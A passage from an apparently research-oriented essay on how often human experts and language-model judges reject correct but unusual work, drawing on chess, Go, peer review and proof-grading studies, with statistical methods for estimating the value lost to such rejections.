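This works like an overseer who demands more evidence for stranger moves. Suppose the human model gives a familiar move a 50% chance and an odd one a chance of 1 in 10,000, which was AlphaGo's estimate for move 37. The program will play the odd move as often as the familiar one only if its value is higher by $\lambda\ln 5000$, or about $8.5\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and values are win probabilities, the odd move must be better by 8.5 percentage points. If it were better by only 4 points, the program would usually play the familiar move instead. The program could never play a move to which the human model gave no chance.

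In chess and Go, the researchers used ordinary tree search guided by the human-trained model. This search approximately optimises an objective of this kind, but with the divergence measured in the opposite direction. A search setting called $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls the penalty. High values keep the program close to the model, and low values let it rely more on the search. For chess they used three versions of Maia, which imitate players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900, and for Go they used a network trained on professional games. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each program predicted correctly when searching 50 lines of play per move, with standard errors of about 0.1 or less.

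| Search setting | Chess, 1100 | Chess, 1500 | Chess, 1900 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| $c_{\text{puct}}=10$ | 51.2 | 52.7 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| $c_{\text{puct}}=5$ | **51.3** | **52.9** | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| $c_{\text{puct}}=2$ | 50.8 | 52.8 | **54.3** | **58.5** |
| $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ | 49.5 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| $c_{\text{puct}}=0.5$ | 47.4 | 50.1 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

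At first, more freedom to search makes the program both stronger and more humanlike. Some settings that improved prediction of human moves also won more than 90% of games against the same model without search. This happens because the imitation model doesn't look ahead, which makes it weaker than the people it imitates, who do. The strongest Maia plays clearly below the level of the players it learned from, except in the fastest games, where people also have to rely on intuition. A little search corrects blunders that those players would have noticed.

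With still more freedom, the program begins to act on differences in value that the human players do not see, and it predicts their moves less accurately. This happens at a freer setting for stronger players: prediction peaked at 5 for players rated 1100 and 1500, but at 2 for players rated 1900. Search also helped the 1900 model most. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and are more sensitive to small advantages, so a freer search describes them better. Some of the unusual moves at the lowest settings may be mistakes, since 50 lines is a shallow search.

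An overseer who distrusted every unusual move might therefore lose little while a system was still catching up with human experts. The chess and Go results cannot show how much such an overseer would lose later. The researchers did not match these programs against a full-strength engine, so there is no top score from which to calculate the retained gain.

The paper's results for Diplomacy do include a program without the penalty. Diplomacy is a seven-player strategy game in which each player has to anticipate the others, and the researchers used the version without talking. Against a mixed pool of programs, the average scores were 7.9% for the imitation model, 31.3% for search without a penalty, and 32.9% for search with a small penalty ($\lambda=0.001$). The retained gain is therefore 107%, although the 1.6-point advantage over unpenalised search could be chance. Staying close to human play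 may help in Diplomacy, since some of the other players in the pool behaved like humans. But every version of the search chose from at most 30 options that the human-trained model rated as likely, so the test excluded the truly strange moves that matter most here.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

None of these experiments asked a person to judge a move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) came closer, in a study involving four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers investigated whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, had ideas that people lacked and could learn.

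The researchers looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then searched the program's network for patterns of activity, which they called concepts, that separated its chosen line of play from inferior ones. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

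Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move and analysis for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing the analysis | New puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
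| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If the improvement is real, some of what looks like an inability to understand strong play is only a lack of exposure, which an overseer could reduce by studying a few worked examples.

The evidence for that is suggestive at best. An extra two or three correct answers out of 12 could easily be luck for any one player. No control group of grandmasters solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, or after seeing analysis of unrelated positions. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice, or from players learning that the answer was usually a surprising move. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility, but think players of this calibre are less susceptible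 to it because they look for unobvious ideas all the time.

The choice of puzzles also affects both columns of the table. The researchers chose positions for their novelty, so the 25% success rate beforehand does not measure how often grandmasters miss AlphaZero's move in ordinary games. They also discarded the concepts that a weaker program could not learn, and people might have found those harder too, so the improvement afterwards may be larger than it would be for a typical strange but good move.

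Treating AlphaZero's move as the only right answer probably makes the grandmasters look worse than they were. Several moves in a position can be almost equally good, and the study did not record how much each wrong answer reduced the chance of winning. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn advance weakened the opposing king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. That may be a deep idea, but AlphaZero's own analysis of the main line ended with White only slightly better. Evaluating each answer with another engine would separate serious mistakes from choices between almost equally good moves.

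### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Strong programs also changed how professionals play Go, which gives a rough idea of how much good play they had been missing. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the Go program KataGo found its own preferred alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each. The quality of the human move, in percentage points, was

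$$\text{quality}=100-\big(w_{\text{AI}}-w_{\text{human}}\big)$$

A move as good as KataGo's scores 100, and one that lowers the chance of winning by 3 percentage points scores 97. The bracketed term is the loss from refusing a move, with the human's move standing in for the overseer's alternative.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in the historical record. Before the programs arrived, these novel moves were about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

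Before the programs, professionals' new moves were on average worse than their familiar ones, which suggests they had good reason to distrust departures from known play. An overseer who rejects unfamiliar moves may also be right more often than not and still reject most of the good ones. The programs seem to have helped players tell which new moves were worth trying.

Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves. If gains of 0.6 points per move simply added up, they would come to about 18 points of winning chance against an opponent who had not improved. This estimate is crude, because win probabilities do not simply add over a game. But it shows how small misjudgements, made often, could lose more than occasionally missing a move as brilliant as move 37.

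Several checks suggest that the players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has left known sequences, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from simulated AI games to the historical record, so that copied AI moves would be less likely to count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

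This still compares two periods, so anything else that changed in professional Go after 2016 could have contributed to the difference. Using KataGo as the judge is another weakness, because players who study with programs may learn to favour the same moves, including any mistaken ones, and KataGo would then give them higher scores for matching its own choices. Checking the results with an engine trained in a different way would help.

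Shin and colleagues also noticed a slight rise and fall in the quality of the first ten moves during the 1980s. They speculate that players found better openings, failed to see their value and went back to worse ones. If they are right, experts gave up good strategies they had already tried. No one has tested this explanation.

### Choosing a move and approving it

All four studies recorded or modelled what people would play. An overseer has an easier task, because the move is already on the board and only needs a yes or no. If someone would choose a share $c$ of the good moves unprompted, and would accept a share $a$ of the rest when shown them, the false rejection rate is

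$$q=(1-c)(1-a)$$

This assumes that people approve of moves they would have chosen themselves. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 25% of the first set of puzzles, so they would have refused it in at most 75%. If they had accepted half of the moves they did not choose, the refusal rate would have been 37.5%, and if they had accepted 90%, it would have been only 7.5%. Choice data measure $c$ but not $a$, so they give an upper limit that may be far above the true rate.

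The grandmasters' comments suggest that $a$ was well above zero, at least when they could see AlphaZero's analysis. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, quotes them at greater length. The player who had put the bishop on the natural square called AlphaZero's alternative "clever" and explained why it worked. The same player called a quiet queen move useful, but part of the plan behind it "not natural". In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. These counted as failures, but a player who seriously considers a move might well approve it if another player proposed it.

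However, these comments do not measure approval. The players knew the moves came from AlphaZero and could see its calculations, so some of their praise may have been deference. During training, an overseer might see only the move. The comments also include an apparent false rejection. One grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move that kept an extra pawn. AlphaZero had calculated the same reply and evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The grandmaster had already seen analysis of similar positions, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the rejection.

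Approval does not guarantee understanding either. In another puzzle based on the same concept, the same grandmaster had found AlphaZero's first move but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan. An overseer in that position would have approved the right first move without seeing the whole plan, and might then have rejected the queen move. Testing moves in isolation would not reveal this, so some trials should show the agent's whole sequence, one move after another.

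Experiments since 2025 have not settled how often players refuse good engine moves. Narayanan and colleagues imposed moves on their players, who could not refuse them. Wolczynski and colleagues recorded acceptance separately from choice, but they studied personal finance, and their advice was never wrong, so accepting all of it was the best policy. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, lists reliance on advice among the topics studied in human players. But no published experiment appears to have asked players to accept or refuse engine moves selected for being improbable, some good and some bad, and then measured the loss from their refusals.

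Such an experiment would need fairly few resources. With 100 unfamiliar valid moves, a measured rejection rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Judging 100 moves is a lot to ask of one grandmaster, since each of the four in the AlphaZero study solved only about 24 to 31 different puzzles. Amateurs are easier to recruit, and the gap between their play and the engine's is even larger. Testing players at several ratings, with moves chosen to be improbable at each level, would also show whether false rejections become more common or more harmful as the gap between overseer and engine widens.

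## Testing how often experts and model judges reject correct but unusual work

Most of the work that an overseer might have to judge has no equivalent of a chess engine to check it. The most trusted check on a mathematical proof, a physics calculation or a research proposal is usually an answer key, a panel of specialists or what happens years later. Several studies have tested how well people and AI models judge such work, but hardly any set out to measure how often they wrongly reject unusual work, so the results need some reworking to address that question.

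### How to run a rejection study

To measure how often mathematicians reject correct proofs that take an unusual route, a study needs both standard and unusual proofs. As with chess moves, it needs incorrect examples of each as well as correct ones. Researchers could find problems that have both kinds of proof, then plant a similar error in a copy of each proof. Each judge should see only one version of a problem, because comparing versions would reveal the error.

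The unusual items have to match the standard ones in quality, since unusual work is often worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had language models write more than 90,000 research proposals and compared them with papers that people later published. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. The paper takes this as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked by human researchers. That is plausible, but reviewers prejudiced against unusual ideas would have given the same ratings. Separating the two explanations requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the reviewers.

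The judges should not know who or what produced an item, how many items are valid, or that the study is about unusual work. A judge who knows that a proof came from a very strong AI system may defer to it, while one who dislikes AI may be too quick to reject it.

The judge should accept or reject each item, then give a confidence level. The judge must always choose because approval-based training needs a verdict on every action. The confidence level shows whether the judge nearly accepted a rejected proof or was sure about rejecting it.

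Judges should be allowed to answer "cannot tell" before they are forced to give a verdict, and the researcher should report these abstentions separately. Suppose a judge sees 100 unusual valid proofs, accepts 70, rejects 10 and abstains on 20. The false rejection rate is 12.5% if the abstentions are left out and 30% if they count as rejections. The 30% figure is the relevant one if an action needs the overseer's endorsement to be approved.

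*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of human proof grading. In it, 13 former olympiad contestants and finalists graded 5,062 proofs written by AI models, mostly for school-level competitions. Graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a solution too complex or convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the corpus. That figure excludes the proofs they declined to grade, which could easily have included correct but baffling arguments.

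Several judges should grade each item, and the same judges should regrade some items weeks later with the notation changed. If judges rejected 10% of one type of valid proof and 30% of the other, with 100 proofs of each type, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

### Poor discrimination and strict thresholds

A judge may reject good unusual work because they cannot tell it from bad work, or because they can tell but hold it to a higher standard. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that each item gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Valid items make a better impression on average than invalid ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every item whose impression is above some threshold.

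Let $H$ be the share of valid items that the judge accepts and $F$ the share of invalid items that the judge accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The quantity $d'$ measures how well the judge tells valid items from invalid ones, with 0 for pure guessing. Strictness is measured by $c$, which is positive if the judge leans towards rejection and negative if the judge leans towards acceptance.

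Suppose two judges perform identically on familiar work, and both reject 30% of unfamiliar valid items:

| | Valid items accepted | Invalid items accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges, familiar work | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Judge A, unfamiliar work | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Judge B, unfamiliar work | 70% | 47% | 0.60 | −0.22 |

Judge A understands unfamiliar work as well as familiar work but applies a stricter threshold to it. If A used its usual threshold, it would accept 90% of the unfamiliar valid items and 20% of the invalid ones. Judge B already uses the usual threshold but can barely tell valid unfamiliar work from invalid. To accept 90% of the valid items, B would have to accept about 75% of the invalid ones. Asking B to be more open-minded would therefore do mostly harm, and B needs better explanations or tools. Researchers could not distinguish these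 two problems by testing the judges only on valid items.

The formulas assume that impressions of valid items vary as much as impressions of invalid items. The confidence levels can be used to check this, because treating each level as an extra threshold gives another pair of values for $H$ and $F$. If the assumption holds, $d'$ will be about the same for every pair.

### Random disagreement and shared bias

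Suppose several judges each reject 30% of the unusual valid proofs. If they make their mistakes independently, two judges will both reject the same proof only 9% of the time. A majority vote among three judges would reject 22% of these proofs, and a majority vote among five would reject 16%. But if all the judges reject the same proofs, two judges will both reject a proof 30% of the time, and a majority vote will also reject 30%, however many judges there are.

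Asking judges to assess the same proof more than once helps to find the source of the errors. A judge who reverses a verdict on the same proof is inconsistent. If judges stick to their own verdicts but disagree with one another, the cause is probably individual taste, and a mixed panel would help. If nearly all of them reject the same valid proofs, they share a bias. It is a bias against novelty only if they reject the matched standard proofs less often.

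Random errors can also look like bias against unusual work. If most valid work would pass comfortably, a judge who finds unusual work harder to follow will make more random errors on it and so reject more of it. The invalid items reveal the difference, because such a judge will also accept invalid proofs more often when they are unusual, as Judge B does.

### What peer review shows about people

The best-known experiment on how experts score novel work comes from medical research funding. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, recruited 142 researchers to score 150 short proposals. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores. The experimenters measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject keywords had never appeared together in an earlier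 paper.

Highly novel proposals received lower scores. In a 2012 working paper on the same experiment, a rise of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this penalty.

This is good evidence that experts score proposals lower for being novel, but it does not give a false rejection rate. Random assignment kept evaluators from choosing which proposals to score, but the novel proposals could still have differed in quality from the others, because novelty is a property of the proposal itself. The experimenters adjusted for signs of quality, but nobody knew which projects would have succeeded, so the novel ones may have deserved somewhat lower scores.

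Random assignment does support another of their findings, that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. An overseer with deep knowledge of a subject may therefore reject more work in it than a generalist would. Whether those extra rejections are mistakes is unknown, for the same reason.

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals and counted citations to the 808 that were eventually published. The editors and reviewers showed some skill, since papers rejected without review later received fewer citations than those rejected after review, and papers with higher reviewer scores were cited more. But the journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

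The journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so editors choosing at random at that rate would have rejected all 14 about 40% of the time. The result suggests that the editors were not especially good at spotting future successes, but it doesn't show that they were prejudiced against them. Citation counts are also doubtful as a trusted measure, because they reflect popularity and because authors may have improved their papers after the rejection. They also don't show whether the papers were unusual, so the 14 rejections are not evidence about novelty.

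Two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured something different again. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Both accepted 22 papers, and each accepted about as many that the other rejected. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had roughly an even chance with the other. If both had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%, so the committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

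These figures measure inconsistency between reviewers, which is compatible with any level of bias, although people sometimes cite them as proof that reviewers reject good new ideas. For example, two committees that both refused every unusual paper would agree perfectly about unusual papers. The distinction matters because an author can resubmit a paper that was unlucky. Random refusals in training also tend to average out over many attempts, while a shared bias does not. To test for bias, the organisers would have needed an independent rating of each paper's novelty and a later measure of its worth. They could then have compared how often both committees rejected good novel papers and good conventional ones.

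### How model judges handle unusual proofs

Proofs are easier to study than proposals because a specialist with enough time can usually determine whether a proof is valid. Judging proofs is also closer to the overseer's job in AI training, where language models already do much of the grading.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five AI models had written for university-level problems. Experts were told to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution, and they passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven language models then graded the same proofs, and the table shows three of them. The paper gives both error rates for DeepSeek-V3. For the other two judges, the rejection rate is calculated from the share of all proofs they passed. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas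 for $d'$ and $c$.

| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.3% | 39.6% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 9% | 38.0% | 1.67 | −0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 2% | 74.8% | 1.30 | −1.32 |

DeepSeek-V3 rejected the largest share of valid proofs of any judge, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted by far the largest share of invalid ones. The two were almost equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones and differed mainly in strictness. Replacing Llama with DeepSeek would therefore roughly halve the false acceptances but multiply the false rejections by about five. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both types than DeepSeek.

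All three leaned towards acceptance overall, but this varied by subject. In combinatorics, some judges gave much higher scores than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to proofs that leave out routine steps, which an expert fills in without noticing and a model judge penalises. In the study of algorithms, they suspect that judges marked down correct answers for departing from familiar templates. These explanations are plausible but untested, since nobody rated how unusual each proof was. They also acknowledge that their experts may have missed some valid non-standard proofs, so the true false rejection rates could be higher than those in the table.

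Evidence from school exams suggests that model judges grade unfamiliar work less accurately, with more errors in both directions. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared how four models graded 224 student answers and 224 model-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 28.7% of the student answers but only 12.8% of the model-written ones. The students' reasoning was also harder for a language model to predict. Two human graders never differed by two points or more on a sample of 50 student answers, so the marking rules were clear enough for people to apply consistently.

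The researchers then examined 64 of Gemini's large errors. In 18, the student had skipped steps or used a non-standard format that confused Gemini. In the other 46, Gemini had mostly been too generous, giving credit for faulty calculations or overlooking gaps in the logic. This pattern looks more like Judge B's problem than Judge A's. Telling Gemini to be more lenient with unusual answers might have reduced some of the 18 errors and worsened many of the 46.

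*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of answers to maths, science and general questions. The three best judges were wrong on 10–11% of the items. Roughly 60–65% of those errors were false acceptances, so false rejections were about 4% of all verdicts.

The share of a judge's errors that are false rejections depends on how much of the work is valid. If a judge rejects 10% of valid answers and accepts 30% of invalid ones, false rejections make up 25% of its errors when half the answers are valid and 75% when 90% are valid. As the systems in training improve and produce more valid work, false rejections will make up a growing share of the errors even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

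On competition maths, the judges occasionally rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. These are the closest examples in these experiments to valid work being rejected because it was unfamiliar. However, Laddha and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so some of the rejected derivations may have reached the right answer by a faulty argument. Models often do this. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3, a leading model at the time, lost almost 30% of its score on a set of problems when it needed a valid proof as well as a correct final answer.

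Laddha and colleagues also told judges to be strict or lenient, which changed some weaker models' accuracy a lot. A lenient instruction cut one model's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began accepting wrong answers. A strict instruction cut another's from 87.6% to 75.7% because it began rejecting correct ones. The instructions barely changed the best judges' accuracy when they gave quick verdicts. But accuracy can stay the same while false rejections replace false acceptances, so a rejection study should report the two error rates separately.

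### How an answer key changes the errors

Giving a judge the correct answer seems likely to reduce both types of error. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. Five language models marked the answers with and without a reference solution. The researchers compared these marks with those of three human markers, then looked for cases in which all five models completely contradicted the humans.

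| | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| All models gave full marks, humans gave none | 13 | 2 |
| All models gave no marks, humans gave full marks | 9 | 12 |

The reference solutions removed most of the false acceptances but did not reduce the false rejections, which rose from 9 to 12, a change that could easily be chance. Yeadon and colleagues' explanation is that a model can catch a wrong number by comparing it with the reference, whereas false rejections happen when a model fails to recognise that a correct answer is equivalent or close enough, and a reference gives it a narrower template to match. For example, all five models gave no marks to an answer of 9.361 yards when the textbook had 9.4. They also had trouble with rough estimates and with sound explanations in unexpected words.

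The model judges with a reference also received an instruction to be strict about what earned credit, which may explain some of the change. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same instruction to judges without a reference.

The models also marked answers against false references, made by, for example, flipping a sign or changing a number by a factor of ten. The average error of the five models' combined marks rose from 12.7% of the available marks without a reference to 31.6% with a false one. On five longer questions, every model gave no marks to a fully correct answer. The rank correlation between the models' marks and the human marks was still 0.77, compared with 0.85 without a reference, so the models could still tell better answers from worse ones even though they marked down correct answers that didn't match the reference.

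Supporting material also changes how strictly model judges grade competition proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had language models grade 435 proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. On average, o3 scored the proofs 0.92 points higher than the experts did when it had no supporting material, and 0.38 points lower when it had a marking scheme for the problem. When it also had a reference solution, the average difference was almost zero. Its ranking of the proofs changed much less.

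A judge can have an average grading error close to zero and still be unfair to unusual proofs, because harshness towards them can cancel out generosity towards ordinary ones. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to treat the marking scheme as a guide and to credit valid alternative methods. A rejection study could test whether a model follows the same advice by giving it a scheme based on one proof and asking it to grade a matched proof that uses a different method.

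### When the answer key is wrong

All these error rates depend on the human verdicts being right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that others could check. The AI model GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. With a solver this accurate, a single faulty official answer would double the number of apparent failures.

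As a solver improves, errors in the answer key cause a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, and the solver's mistakes never match those wrong answers. If the solver is wrong on 30% of the problems, about 10% of the answers marked wrong will be right. If it is wrong on only 2%, 71% will be. An answer key that was good enough for testing a weak system can therefore badly mislead people about a strong one.

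Faulty answer keys seem to be common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded results from six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. In many of these cases, the model had solved the problem correctly and the reference solution was wrong.

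Checking only the answers marked wrong is biased, because it can raise a system's score but never lower it. A fair audit would also check a random sample of the answers marked right. Such an audit is possible in physics because experts who disagree about a calculation can redo it or test it numerically.

Human verdicts on proofs also depend on choices about what to allow. In the Open Proof Corpus, judges had to mark a proof incorrect if it relied on a theorem they could not quickly find online, so a valid proof based on a real but obscure result would fail. The rule was sensible because models sometimes invent support for their arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same old olympiad problem in more than 15 solutions, often where it was irrelevant and the model seemed stuck. But a rule that helps prevent false acceptances can also put false rejections into the labels. Dekoninck and colleagues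 trained a model judge on these labels, and such a judge would probably learn the same restriction.

High agreement between judges cannot reveal this problem. Two people graded about 10% of the proofs in the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each judge's error rate $p$ from

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904$$

which gives $p\approx 5\%$. The calculation assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. If both reject the same valid proof because neither can follow it, they agree, and the estimated error rate goes down.

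### When the answer key is expert opinion

Experts who judge research proposals usually have nothing to check their verdicts against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It had models pick which of two proposals was better, then compared the models' picks with experts' ratings.

Comparing a model's judgments with those of experts measures how often they agree, which may differ from how often the model is right. Suppose the experts and the model were each right about 70% of pairs and made their mistakes independently. They would agree on only 58%, even though the model was as accurate as the experts. If two experts agreed with each other more often than that, they might be better judges than the model, or they might only share opinions about what good research looks like, and we couldn't tell which from their labels. When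 experts wrongly dismissed a good idea, a model would score higher by repeating their mistake than by recognising the idea.

A model judge can also give marks close to those of human markers without being able to tell which work is better. In a separate part of their study, Yeadon and colleagues had five people mark 55 scripts of short physics essays. The markers hardly agreed about which scripts were better, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. After seeing some marked examples, the language models came within about 3 marks out of 100 of the human average, closer than the human markers typically came to one another. But the models had only learned what marks people usually give, and they ranked the scripts no better than chance. An overseer tested only on its average distance from expert scores could pass in the same way and be useless for telling a good unusual idea from a bad one.

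Researchers don't have to rely on opinion to judge a piece of work if they know how it turned out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) shows AI models points in a long task where an agent could go in different directions, and labels the better choice using the outcome later recorded for the agent's run. The paper notes that judgements of research ideas often flip once someone carries them out. Researchers can therefore use recorded outcomes to identify good work that experts rejected, provided someone went ahead with it anyway.

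## Estimating the value of strategies that were never tried

When an overseer refuses a strategy, the agent does something else, and usually nobody finds out what the refused strategy would have achieved. A chess engine can evaluate a move that nobody played, but in most work you can only learn what a strategy is worth by carrying it out.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when earlier human decisions determined which cases have one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) gives an example from a company that made small loans. If a new system would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows who was right, but no such record exists if the system would have approved a loan that the officer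 refused. Records therefore reveal false acceptances but not false rejections, so an organisation that learns only from them will probably make its overseers too strict.

A researcher cannot assume that the refused strategies would have done as well as the accepted ones, because the overseer accepted the ones that looked better. If 80% of the accepted strategies turn out well, the figure for the refused ones could be 60% or 5%. The researcher could compare each refused strategy with accepted ones that have the same recorded features, but the overseer may have reacted to something that nobody recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a single estimate if the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features, and if every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. When the decision-maker sees unrecorded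 information, the paper gives only a range.

Those conditions are especially doubtful when the missing outcomes depend on the judgement being tested. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes such a case among cardiac arrest patients. Doctors' forecasts influence treatment, and treatment determines which patients get the chance to show whether they would have recovered, so a wrong forecast that a patient will not recover can appear correct.

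### Trying a random share of the rejections

The most direct way to estimate the value of refused strategies is to run a random sample of them in a simulator or a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside harm). The researcher runs each refused strategy and its fallback, which is what the agent did instead, from the same starting point.

Let $g_i$ be the gain from refused strategy $i$ over its fallback on the trusted measure, or zero if the strategy is no better or works by illegitimate means. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the researcher tries it, and let $T_i$ be 1 if the researcher does and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the value forgone is

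$$\hat F=\sum_{i}\frac{T_i}{p_i}\,g_i$$

Inverse-probability weighting counts a strategy with a 5% chance of selection 20 times if it is selected, since it represents about 20 others like it. The estimate is right on average because each strategy's expected contribution is $p_i\times g_i/p_i=g_i$. This holds whatever the overseer's reasons for refusing the strategies, as long as every $p_i$ is above zero and the researcher knows it.

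Suppose an overseer has refused 1,000 strategies and a researcher tries 50 of them at random. Four beat their fallbacks, by 10 points on average. This suggests that about 8% of the refused strategies were good. Scaling up from 50 strategies to 1,000 gives an estimated loss of $4\times10\times20=800$ points. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the share of good strategies runs from about 2% to 19%. Even if every good strategy is worth exactly 10 points, the corresponding interval for the loss is about 200 to 1,900 points.

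To turn the 8% into a false rejection rate, the researcher also needs to know how many good strategies the overseer accepted. If it accepted 320, then it rejected about 80 of 400 good strategies, or 20%.

Chance can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose that none of the 1,000 strategies is better than its fallback, but the measured difference in a single run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. About half of the 50 trials will show a gain, averaging 8 points, and the formula will give a loss of 4,000 points when the true loss is zero. Rerunning each strategy that showed a gain, and counting only the second result even if it is negative, removes this error. This method will miss some good strategies that did badly by chance the first time, so it tends to understate the loss.

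Some refused strategies may be too dangerous to try even in a sandbox, and others may depend on real people or markets that the sandbox lacks. The trial can't provide a reliable estimate of their value, so the researcher should count them separately instead of assuming that they resemble the rest.

### Rare strategies with very large gains

Suppose the 1,000 refusals also include one strategy worth 5,000 points. There is a 95% chance that the trial of 50 will not include it, and the estimated loss will then be around 800 points. If the trial does include it, its gain is multiplied by 20 and the estimate is more than 100,000. The true loss is about 5,800. The estimates average out to that over many repetitions, but no single trial comes close to it.

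Adding random trials improves the estimate only slowly. To have a 95% chance of including one particular strategy out of 1,000, the researcher would have to try 950 of them. If 50 random trials produce no huge gains, as many as 6% of the rejected strategies could still have produced them.

It is better to try promising cases more often. If the researcher decides on each strategy independently, the variance of the estimate is

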